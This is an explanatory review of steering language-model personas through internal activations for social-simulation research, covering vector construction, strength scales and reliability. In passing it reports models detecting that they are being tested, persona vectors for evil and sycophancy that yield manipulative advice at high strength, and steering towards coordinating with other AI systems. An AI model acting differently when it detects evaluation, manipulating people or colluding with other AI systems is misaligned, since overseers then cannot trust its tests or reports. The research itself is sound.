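# Steering language-model personas through internal features in simulation research: how well it works and what can go wrong

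## Simulated participants, personas and the inside of a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large body of human writing to continue a text one small piece at a time. Much of that writing records what people believe, want and do, and researchers in economics, psychology, marketing and computer science now use LLMs as stand-ins for people. They give the model a persona, meaning the character it presents (its traits, role, style and stated identity), and collect its answers much as they would a person's.

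Researchers usually set a persona with a written description placed before the questions. Steering is a newer method that leaves the text unchanged and instead changes some of the numbers the model computes while it runs, to shift its behaviour towards caution or warmth, for instance. This does not permanently change the model.

### Three research uses

A simulated participant is a language model that answers a survey or plays an experimental task in place of a person. For example, an economist might put a lottery question to forty copies of a model, each given a description of a different person, before paying people to answer it. The simulation succeeds if the answers resemble those of the population the economist wants to study.

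A user simulator plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system, usually to test that system. For example, a developer can test how a customer-service bot handles angry people by having a second model act angry in several thousand conversations. The simulator's resemblance to people matters only insofar as it makes the bot succeed and fail with simulated users roughly as it would with real ones.

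In a third line of work, experimenters set the character of an AI system, let real people talk to it and measure the effects on them. For example, half the participants might talk to a warm chatbot and half to a cool one. The chatbot does not need to pass for a human, but the two versions must differ only in warmth, since otherwise the experimenters cannot tell what caused a difference in outcome. Selective control means changing the intended trait while leaving other traits and choices as they were. It is also needed for simulated participants and user simulators whenever a researcher varies one trait to see its effect.

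### Setting a persona with a prompt

A prompt is the text given to a model, and the simplest persona prompt is a line of demographics. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, give a typical example: "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man". The researcher then adds whatever a human participant would see, such as a news story and a question about it. By changing the age, sex and ethnicity between runs, the researcher can assemble a sample of any size and make-up.

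Descriptions can be far longer. A "digital twin" is a simulation of one particular person. Researchers create one by including that person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts in the description, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains in its analysis of when such simulations count as evidence. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin a real person's answers to about 500 questions, some 128,000 characters of text.

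Ready-made collections of personas also exist. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 characters from each of six public collections and had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, fill in a personality questionnaire as each character. They then compared the spread of scores with that of a million human respondents. On one of their distance measures, where zero is a perfect match, the model scored 0.37 with no persona and between 0.26 and 0.34 with the six collections. The personas helped, but most of the gap remained even with the best collection.

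### Why simulate people at all

Researchers simulate participants partly because human samples are expensive and slow to collect, some groups are hard to reach, and the people who decline to answer differ from those who agree. Researchers can also give a model the same survey a hundred times without fatigue or memory of earlier rounds affecting its answers. Peng and colleagues add that models can be tested in high-stakes or harmful scenarios that no ethics board would allow with people. Anthis and colleagues also hope for uses such as simulating historical populations and running trials of large policies.

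The usefulness of simulated participants depends on how closely their results match human ones. In July 2026, *Nature* published a prominent test of this by the Harvard psychology researcher Ashwini Ashokkumar and her colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments from the United States with almost 120,000 participants and prompted GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer as invented respondents. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report in the German newspaper *taz*, the respondents' profiles specified age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The researchers predicted the effect of each treatment by comparing the simulated answers across the conditions of each experiment.

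These predictions correlated strongly with the effects in people. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so simple recall is an unlikely explanation. It was also high for well-known open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper from the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-4.

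Steve Bickley, of the economics school at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that GPT-4's estimates of the effects were about twice their real size. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, as taz reports. GPT-4's predictions were much less accurate for a further set of 15 very large studies. A researcher deciding which of five messages to try first could still find such a forecast useful, particularly since the model's forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone.

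A forecast of this kind is much weaker evidence that an effect exists. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Cui and others that repeated 156 published experiments with language models. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The figures vary by model, but if both upper values held for one model, a significant simulated effect would be almost no evidence that people would show it.

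Predicting individuals is harder still. Peng and colleagues compared members of a US panel with their digital twins, built with GPT-4.1, on 164 outcomes across 19 preregistered studies. Measured by closeness to the person's own answers, the twins were 75% accurate, while random answers scored 63%. Twins given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as twins given the person's full 500 answers. Across people, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was about 0.2. It was higher for twins given the full answers than for those given only demographics, so the full answers carried some information about how individuals differ. For estimating a population average, though, the twins' typical error was about what one would expect from asking ten people.

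The twins also resembled one another too much, with answers that varied less than the human ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Scimex's news release on the later journal version, titled *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, describes the twins as tending to stereotype (for example, answering as an average woman rather than a given woman) and as more rational and more optimistic about technology than their human counterparts.

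The *Nature* result and the twin result are compatible. Predicting the average effect of a message requires a fair idea of how messages work on Americans in general, and errors about particular people largely cancel out. Those errors don't cancel out when a twin is used to predict one person's responses.

### The main doubts

Anthis and colleagues broadly support simulation but list five problems: answers that vary too little, systematic errors about particular social groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers that arise from processes quite unlike human ones, and failure in untested situations. They illustrate the first with a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always chose 19 or 20.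 They conclude that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm, and they treat the five problems as solvable.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* that the fault lies with both the models and the people who design the simulations, who tend to reduce emotions and motives to a few categories and then validate the result poorly. Two of their objections are hard to answer by building a better model. Text about famous experiments is in the training data, so a model may repeat a published finding instead of reacting to the situation. Recent models can also often detect that they are being tested and infer the purpose of the test, which experimenters normally try hard to hide from human subjects.

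Their numerical evidence is mixed in quality. Of the six gaps they tabulate, mostly for GPT-4 and its contemporaries, three concern competence at diagnosing patients, recognising emotions or making money by trading. Whether a model that trades worse than people is also a poor *simulation* of a trader depends on what mistakes it makes. In another entry, personas account for under 10% of the variance in human annotations, which the authors interpret as a sign that models hold their roles weakly. It could equally mean that a short description of a person does little to predict how that person will answer.

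Another objection is that replacing participants conflicts with the values underlying research with human participants, as Agnew and others argue in a review cited by Anthis and colleagues. More accurate simulations would not resolve this conflict. The objection is strongest when simulated answers displace the views of people the study claims to represent, and much weaker when a simulation only helps researchers choose which study to run.

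### What a prompt does not control

Steering appeals to researchers partly because small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the results a lot. In *Benevolent Dictators*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game without assigned personas. In this game, one player receives a sum of money and decides alone how much to give another. The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions, repeated each ten times, and varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation).

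Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the unit was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin". The system prompt of DeepSeek's commercial chatbot made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek's own model hardly moved from an equal split under any variation, so the sensitivity depends on the model. People in this game keep more than two thirds on average, while most of the models typically split the money equally, so a model's stability did not show that it was realistic. Each model also extracted the final numbers from its own free-text answers, which may have added some noise.

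A persona description also brings in more than its literal content. Anthis and colleagues note that mentioning ethnicity might steer a model towards text in which people discuss ethnicity, such as a blog post about race, when the researcher only wanted a respondent of that ethnicity.

Companies train most models to be helpful assistants, and some of the resulting agreeableness persists whatever character the prompt describes. In trust games, GPT-4 was more trusting than people are, and simply telling it to trust the other player changed its choices, though the same instruction would not have changed people's choices. The problem seems to get worse in long conversations. In one of the results that Wang and colleagues collect, GPT-4's rating for human-likeness fell from 51% after three turns to 13% after twenty, although its assistant-like manner may not be the only cause.

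Finally, a prompt does not reveal the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes inside a model. Suppose a model that has read "you are a cautious person" picks the safe option in a lottery. It may have weighed the risk differently, or it may have matched the word "cautious" to the word "safe". If asked to explain its choice, the model produces more text, which may not describe what happened inside it. This is a serious limitation for social scientists who want to study a mechanism rather than just obtain a plausible answer.

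### Tokens, layers, activations and features

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands of entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer the model mixes in information from other tokens and computes a new vector for every position, so the vector for "bank" differs depending on whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. The numbers at each layer are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it selects an unlikely token.

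Activations hold what the model has computed so far about grammar, meaning and the task, though they look like noise to a human reader. Treating the numbers as coordinates shows how a trait could appear in them. Two numbers fix a point on a map. Several thousand fix a point in a space that nobody can picture, but distance and direction still make sense there. Suppose a researcher feeds a model a few hundred passages in which someone takes a gamble and a few hundred in which someone declines one, and records the activations at one layer. If the two groups of points cluster in different places, the direction from the "declines" cluster to the "gambles" cluster may track something like appetite for risk.

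A feature is a pattern of this sort that researchers have linked to a concept or trait. Fan and colleagues describe two tools for finding features. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a chosen trait in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a small number of active features out of many thousands, and it can reveal traits that nobody thought to look for.

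Finding a direction shows that the information is present, but not that the model's choices depend on it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means pushing the activations along the direction and observing whether the choices change. Fan and colleagues liken the procedure to breeding a mouse with one altered gene. Researchers can also set the steering strength to any number, whereas adjectives in a prompt come in a few rough grades (cautious, very cautious).

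All this assumes that a trait corresponds to a direction, a hypothesis with considerable support and some known exceptions. Models appear to use the same numbers to represent many concepts, so steering one concept may change others. Anthis and colleagues list steering as a promising way to add human variety to simulations, but they also cite studies that found limited usefulness and harmful side effects, and they advise caution in applied work until there is more validation.

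Steering also requires access to the activations, which companies that offer a model only through a website or paid interface do not normally give to outside researchers. Most studies therefore use open-weight models. Fan and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The *Nature* and digital-twin results rest mainly on the closed models GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so a good match between GPT-4 and American survey respondents does not guarantee that a steered Llama will match them too. Open weights do make studies easier to repeat, because a downloaded model stays the same. As Bickley notes, a company can alter or retire a proprietary model without notice, and other researchers then cannot repeat the study.

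## How a steering direction is built and applied

Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running vector that passes on to the next layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and steering adds one more term to it. If h is the vector at a chosen layer and token, v the steering vector and λ the steering strength, the steered vector is

h' = h + λv

The later layers then use h' instead of h. A positive λ pushes the model towards the trait, a negative λ pushes it away, and λ = 0 leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers obtain v in four main ways, which need different data and can give quite different vectors for nominally the same trait.

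### Subtracting one average from another

In the simplest method, the researcher averages the activations at one layer over a set of texts that show the trait and subtracts the average over a set that shows its opposite:

v = mean(h, trait) − mean(h, opposite)

Subtraction largely cancels whatever the two sets of texts have in common, such as topic and grammar, so the texts should differ as little as possible apart from the trait. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs that differ in a single token. They ran each of a set of two-option multiple-choice questions through the model twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once ending in the other letter. They recorded the activations at the letter and averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs, which removes much of the noise that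 a single pair would leave. The procedure involves no training and took under five minutes on one GPU. The letter still differs within each pair, so if the answer showing the behaviour were always (A), the direction v would partly encode the letter A.

Activations at an answer letter may also not represent the behaviour the letter stands for, because the researcher supplied the letter and the model didn't choose it. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) draw this conclusion in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* using an example from Llama 2 7B Chat, though one example can only illustrate the problem. They took a question about buried gold and appended the answer in favour of keeping it secretly. Even with a wealth-seeking vector added, the model went on to advise against keeping the gold.

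The persona-vector pipeline of Chen and others (2025) uses the model's own responses instead. It takes a trait's name and a short description as input. Lambert (2026) sets out the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A capable language model writes pairs of system prompts, one meant to bring the trait out and one meant to suppress it. The model to be steered then responds under both prompts. The researchers average its activations over the tokens of each response, average again over all responses to each type of prompt, and take the difference between the two averages. They repeat this at several layers and keep the vector with the strongest steering effect.

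Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The automation is attractive for simulation research because a one-sentence definition of thrift could in principle produce a thrift vector. But the vector captures the difference between two performances, and both depend on how language models portray the trait.

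A steering vector also depends on what the concept is contrasted with. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, uses responses that incorporate a concept as positive examples and the model's ordinary responses to other instructions as negative ones. A vector built this way points from ordinary text towards the concept, so subtracting it may not produce the concept's opposite. A caution vector built by contrast with reckless texts may differ from one built by contrast with neutral texts. The contrast can also be between roles. Lambert describes a direction that Lu and others built by subtracting the average over role-played characters from the average for the default assistant. Other researchers have built a direction for the role of the user.

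Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of building a risk-taking vector on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B). Some vectors came from contrasting instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game, and others from contrasting descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality profiles that never mention risk. They built one vector without writing contrasting texts. For that one, they sorted the boards of a card game by how many cards the model was expected to turn over, then subtracted the average activations for the cautious boards from those for the bold ones. The vectors that changed the model's questionnaire answers were nearly perpendicular to those that changed its play, even though all nine could be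 labelled "risk-taking".

### Using the weights of a probe

Training a probe produces a list of weights w and an offset b. The probe scores a new vector h as w·h + b, where w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products. A high score indicates the trait. To steer, the researcher divides w by its length to keep only its direction, then adds a multiple of the result to h.

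Fan and colleagues built their risk probe from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's own choices. They offered the model a lottery many times with different rewards, and labelled each trial "high" in risk-taking if the model took the gamble and "low" if it didn't. In each trial they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole question. They then put the activations on a common scale and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from them. The creativity task had no such choice to use as a label, so they had GPT-5 score the model's ideas and split them into high and low at the median score.

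The probe classified 82% of held-out preference trials correctly, but it may have detected large rewards rather than an attitude to risk. The model mostly gambles when the reward is large, so a probe that detects large rewards could do well on these trials. Steering along its direction might then have an effect like raising the reward, which would also produce more gambling. A researcher could separate the two explanations by training the probe on trials with the same reward in which different personas made different choices.

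A probe's direction usually differs from the difference in means, even when both come from the same data. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) describe the geometry in *Inference-Time Intervention*, where they steered LLaMA-family models towards truthful answers. The difference in means runs from the centre of one group to that of the other. The probe's weights are perpendicular to the boundary that best separates the groups, so they give less weight to numbers that vary a lot within each group. This helps with classification, but later layers may depend on the numbers that the probe discounts.

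*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison of difference in means and a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 test prompts for each of six behaviours. The success rate is the increase in the share of outputs that show the desired behaviour. Difference in means did better than the probe on three behaviours, equally well on two and worse on one. The largest gap was 38% against 24%, for willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. The other gaps were three prompts or fewer.

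A single direction may miss part of a trait. Li and colleagues found their best truthfulness direction in LLaMA-7B, then trained a second probe that had to be perpendicular to it. This second probe still separated true from false answers better than chance.

### Raising or lowering a labelled feature

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no examples of the trait. The SAE's encoder turns h into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h. Training penalises both the approximation error and the total activity in z. Fan and colleagues used an SAE that Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, had trained on chat data at layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Goodfire labelled the SAE's 65,536 features by having Anthropic's model Claude interpret the texts that activate each one. Goodfire also removed 3.5% of the features as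 socially harmful, which could hinder researchers who want to simulate hostility or prejudice.

To steer feature i, the researcher changes its entry and decodes the result:

z' = z + α·e_i

h' = decode(z')

Here e_i is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so a positive α raises feature i and a negative α lowers it.

The decoder doesn't reproduce h exactly but leaves a remainder ε, so h = decode(z) + ε. Replacing h with decode(z') discards ε. Suppose h is (1, 2, 2) and the SAE reconstructs it as (1, 1.8, 1.9), leaving a remainder of (0, 0.2, 0.1). Raising a feature that adds 0.5 to the third number gives (1, 1.8, 2.4), and adding the remainder back gives (1, 2, 2.5). The remainder may carry information about the question or about another trait. It is lost even at α = 0, so a study that steers without it should compare its results with both the ordinary model and a run in which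 h is replaced by its SAE reconstruction with no features changed.

Fan and colleagues' formula for SAE steering has no term for the remainder. Adding it back simplifies the operation. The decoder stores one vector d_i for each feature, and raising the feature by α changes the decoded result by exactly α·d_i. The steered vector is therefore h' = h + α·d_i, which is the ordinary steering formula with v = d_i. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, use this shortcut. They multiply d_i by the highest value the feature reached in training, scale the result by a chosen coefficient and add it to h, so the SAE doesn't have to run while the model generates text. Researchers can instead set the feature to the same value at every token, rather than shifting it from whatever level the text produced.

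The researcher must still find the right feature among tens of thousands. Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that describe opposite behaviour in the same situation, and kept the features that were active much more often in one side of the pairs. They then steered with each candidate at strengths from −5 to 5 and had another language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, judge whether the answers shifted steadily as the strength changed, with some human checking. They needed the steering test because a feature that responds strongly to a trait in the input does not always change the output when raised, so a label based on the texts that activate a feature is only a guess about what steering with it will do.

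This may help explain why published results on SAE steering disagree. In AxBench, SAE features performed worse than differences in means on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small Google models. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and nearly matched LoRA, a light form of retraining, on the same benchmark. The supervision makes this approach less convenient than using a ready-made dictionary.

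Researchers can also use an SAE to clean a vector built by another method. Zhao and colleagues kept only the features that best distinguished positive from negative examples, rebuilt the activations from those features, and took the difference in means. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate for sycophancy rose from 16% to 20–26%, depending on how many features they kept, while the rate for refusal fell from 34% to 26–32%. Each prompt accounts for two percentage points, so the evidence for an improvement is modest.

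### Training the vector itself

A difference in means or a probe summarises activations the model has already produced, and the researcher learns only afterwards whether adding the vector changes the output. Cao and colleagues instead train the vector to have the desired effect. They use questions, each paired with a preferred response that shows the trait and a dispreferred response that shows its opposite. Training changes only the entries of v and leaves the model's weights fixed.

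Training starts with v at zero. At each step the program draws a batch of questions and picks a sign d, either +1 or −1, at random. It adds d·v to the activations at the chosen layer and computes two quantities for each question:

R = log [P(preferred response, steered) / P(preferred response, unsteered)]

S = log [P(dispreferred response, steered) / P(dispreferred response, unsteered)]

It then changes v slightly to reduce the loss,

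loss = −log σ(d·β·(R − S))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the steered model may depart from the original.

At the start R and S are both zero, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If, after some training, adding v triples the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the dispreferred one, R − S is about 1.79 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.61. When d is −1, the loss falls only if the dispreferred response becomes more likely relative to the preferred one. The random sign trains one vector to work in both directions, whereas a vector trained only by addition might do nothing useful when subtracted.

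Cao and colleagues developed the method because vectors taken directly from activations sometimes failed to change what the model wrote. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues used it to train the vector for their companionship trial (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). It takes more computation than subtracting averages and needs full responses of both kinds. It also depends just as much on well-matched examples. If the warm responses in the training data are also longer, making responses longer will reduce the loss, so the trained warmth vector will also change length.

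### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers usually steer in the middle layers of the network. Early layers mostly process low-level features of the text, and the last layers are close to choosing the next token. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects at layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. Studies of larger models have used quite different depths. Fan and colleagues steered with their probe at layer 48 of 80, while Kirk and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

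These choices rest on different criteria. Fan and colleagues chose the layer where the probe best classified held-out trials, but adding a vector there may not change behaviour the most. Panickssery and colleagues measured the steering effect directly, but they used the same held-out questions to evaluate the method, which tends to inflate the result slightly. Some researchers avoid picking a single layer. Kocielnik and colleagues add vectors across a band of middle layers, and Li and colleagues steer inside selected attention heads, the components within a layer that bring in information from other tokens.

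The researcher has to choose which tokens to record activations from and which to add the vector to. Recording at the last prompt token captures the model's state just before it responds. Averaging over a whole response, as in the persona-vector pipeline, captures how the model writes when it shows the trait. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector only to tokens after the user's prompt, while Cao and colleagues add it to every token. In a simulated survey, steering every token also changes how the model processes the question and any description of the respondent. A "pessimism" vector could then make the model interpret a neutral question as gloomy. That might be realistic, but it is a different manipulation from making the answer gloomier.

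### What the strength number means

The steering strength looks like a dose, but studies define its unit differently. A small example with three numbers in place of several thousand shows how much this matters. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1, 2) for texts with the trait and (1, 1, 0) for texts with its opposite. Then

v = (3, 1, 2) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 2)

The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so v has length √8, or about 2.83. Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector u = (0.71, 0, 0.71), which has length 1 and the same direction as v.

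Suppose a token has h = (1, 2, 2), whose norm is 3. Its projection on u, which measures how far h extends in the trait's direction, is (1 + 2)/√2 ≈ 2.12. Adding a vector of length c in the direction of u raises the projection by c. The table applies four definitions of strength to this token, assuming that projections across many texts have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| How the study defines strength | Stated number | Length added | New projection |
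|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length along u | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.62 |
| Share of the norm of h | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.02 |
| Standard deviations of the projection | 1 | 0.5 | 2.62 |
| Copies of the original v | 1 | 2.83 | 4.95 |

The smallest stated number, 0.3, produces a larger push than one standard deviation does. The last two rows both have a strength of 1, but one push is more than five times as long as the other. Only the push defined as a fraction of the norm changes with the token's norm. If the next token's activations had a norm of 6, a strength of 0.3 would add 1.8 instead of 0.9.

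Studies use most of these definitions, so their steering strengths cannot be compared by the stated numbers. Fan and colleagues multiply a unit vector by a fixed number when they steer with a probe. Li and colleagues introduced the standard-deviation scale in work on truthfulness, and Kocielnik and colleagues adapted it. Panickssery and colleagues add multiples of the original difference in means. Studies of SAE features use other scales. Fan and colleagues let α run from −1 to 1, while Zhang and colleagues use multiples of a feature's maximum activation. Steering at ten layers also adds more in total than steering at one layer with the same stated strength.

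Researchers usually raise the steering strength until the trait shows clearly, stopping before the text deteriorates. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range after assessments by GPT-4 and human readers showed worse writing at large multipliers. Kirk and colleagues began with multipliers between −20 and 20 and ended with −1 to 1. Small changes in strength can have large effects. Lambert describes a model steered with the "evil" persona vector as giving slightly less ethical advice at 0.5, suggesting manipulation at 1.5 and producing extreme content at 2.5.

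AxBench uses a score that reflects the trade-off. A language model judge rates each answer from 0 to 2, separately, on whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so an unreadable answer scores zero even if it is full of the concept. Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half, so that the choice doesn't inflate the result.

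For simulated participants, it is more meaningful to measure steering strength by its effect on behaviour. Fan and colleagues calibrated the strength, λ, using the reward at which the model switches from the safe option to the gamble in the lottery. A researcher could tune λ until the model switches at the same reward as a particular group of people, although a match on one lottery would not guarantee a match on another task.

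Any large enough change to a model's activations may change its answer, so researchers also need to compare their steering vectors with random ones. Kocielnik and colleagues added eight random directions per model at the same layers and strengths as their real vectors. For every vector, they measured the difference in outcome between adding and subtracting it, then divided by the standard deviation of that difference across the random directions. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random average in the intended direction. This control puts the effects of different vectors on a common scale, which can't be done using steering strength alone.

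### Combining several traits

A realistic persona has more than one trait, and the usual approach is to add the vectors with a separate strength for each:

h' = h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + …

Lambert reports that Feng and others built ten steering vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For nine of the ten, the measured personality score rose almost linearly with steering strength. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors together raised extraversion by 1.13 points but openness by only 0.20, so a researcher cannot assume that a mixture will produce its traits in the proportions specified.

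The formula assumes that each trait can be adjusted independently, which works only if the directions barely overlap. The cosine between two vectors measures their overlap. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If two unit vectors have cosine c, adding a length a of the first and b of the second raises the projection on the first by a + bc. With c = 0.5 and one unit of each, the projection on the first rises by 1.5 instead of 1. Feng and others found small cosines between different dimensions but −0.84 between "outgoing" and "solitary". Those two would nearly cancel if one unit of each were added, raising the projection on either by only 0.16.

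Combining vectors also relies on each one having the same effect on the rest of the network as it would alone. Vectors that are perpendicular at one layer can still affect the same computation in later layers, and a trait that has little effect alone may matter once another is present. Five perpendicular vectors of length 1.5 also add up to one of length 3.35, which may be too strong for fluent text even if each was safe by itself. Cao and colleagues report that their trained vectors can work together, but every trait still needs to be tested in each new combination.

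When two directions overlap, the researcher can subtract from one vector its component along the other, which makes them perpendicular. This is sensible in an experiment that varies extraversion alone, but it may be a mistake in a simulated population, because traits are correlated in people too and removing the overlap could remove something that belongs to both traits.

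## How reliably steering works across behaviours, inputs and models

Steering works far better for some traits than for others, even though the formula is the same, and a vector that works on average can shift individual answers in the wrong direction. Most of the evidence comes from general tests, in which researchers add a vector, collect the model's answers to ordinary questions and have another language model score them. These tests seldom involve simulated participants, but a vector that fails them is unlikely to do better in a simulated survey.

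### Which behaviours respond

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. These included Big Five personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception and sycophancy, types of people (vegans, pirates, athletes), public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting such as writing in capitals. They built a vector for each behaviour with the persona-vector method, using five prompts that encourage the behaviour, five that discourage it and 20 questions. They then added the vector at layer 15. For comparison, they gave the same model and an OpenAI model of the GPT-4 family a short role description in the prompt. GPT-4.1 gave every answer three separate scores from 0 to 100, for how strongly it showed the behaviour, how coherent it was and whether it addressed the question.

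The mean trait scores for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Kind of behaviour | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for format were erratic. Steering produced double spacing well enough, but it was often worse than a plain instruction at producing capitals.

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. Neuroticism changes how a model says almost anything, so adding the same vector throughout can produce it. Playing Marie Curie requires particular facts, and a "Marie Curie vector" doesn't supply them if nothing in the prompt cues them. If this is right, a researcher simulating a 58-year-old nurse with a nervous temperament should describe the nurse in the prompt and use a vector only for the temperament.

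Bas and Novak's own results don't fully support this explanation. In a separate experiment on steering strength, types of person and format cues reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the table, and Bas and Novak don't explain the difference. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both. They also steered every behaviour at a single layer, and they acknowledge that a different layer might work better for the behaviours that failed.

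Steering also produced much less relevant and coherent answers than prompting, which the trait scores don't measure. Mean relevance was 44 for steered answers, against about 79 and 82 for the two prompted models, and mean coherence was 49 against about 88. The judge scored the trait separately, so an answer could score 90 for extraversion while ignoring the question, and in a survey that answer would be missing data. The averages may make steering look worse than it is, because the experiments used strengths from 1 to 20 and it is unclear how much the strongest settings lowered the scores. The relevance rubric also penalised hallucination, so an answer successfully steered towards hallucination automatically lost marks for relevance.

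Increasing the steering strength does not keep strengthening the persona either. Trait scores typically rose at first, peaked at low or moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Bas and Novak also could not tell in advance which vectors would work. Vectors whose positive and negative examples lay further apart did not steer better, with a correlation of −0.045 between separation and trait score across the 50 behaviours. Using more examples did help. For the vegan persona, the case they illustrate, vectors built from larger sets could be applied more strongly before the text broke down.

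The paper lists fine-tuning as a third method but gives no scores for it. In AxBench (January 2025), prompting ranked first and fine-tuning second on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, ahead of differences in means and SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen later succeeded with supervised selection, which suggests that the weak SAE results came more from how people chose features than from the ready-made dictionary. Repeatability is still a problem, because training the same SAE from a different random starting point can yield different features.

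### The same vector on different inputs

An average effect can hide opposite effects on different questions. Suppose a caution vector raises the probability of the cautious answer by 20 percentage points on 70 questions and lowers it by 20 points on another 30. The average is still an 8-point increase, although the vector makes the simulated participant less cautious on 30 of the 100 questions.

Tan and others examined this problem in 2024 for contrastive activation addition, which averages differences between paired answers. As Bas and Novak summarise the work, some behaviours responded well, but many did not respond at any layer or strength. A few were "anti-steerable", meaning the vector produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. Tan and others traced much of the variation between individual inputs to spurious biases. For example, if "yes" is usually the cautious answer in the pairs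 used to build a caution vector, the vector will look effective on similar questions but backfire where "no" is the cautious answer.

Survey researchers have long worded half their items in reverse to correct for people who agree with everything. With little extra work, the same method would reveal a steering vector that makes a model agree with whatever it is asked.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that steering is uneven. When Pres and others, whom Bas and Novak also cite, evaluated contrastive activation addition more strictly, they found it less effective than earlier reports had claimed. Bas and Novak's results extend the point to a wider range of behaviours, but they are averages over many questions, so they give little information about how often a vector backfires on a particular question.

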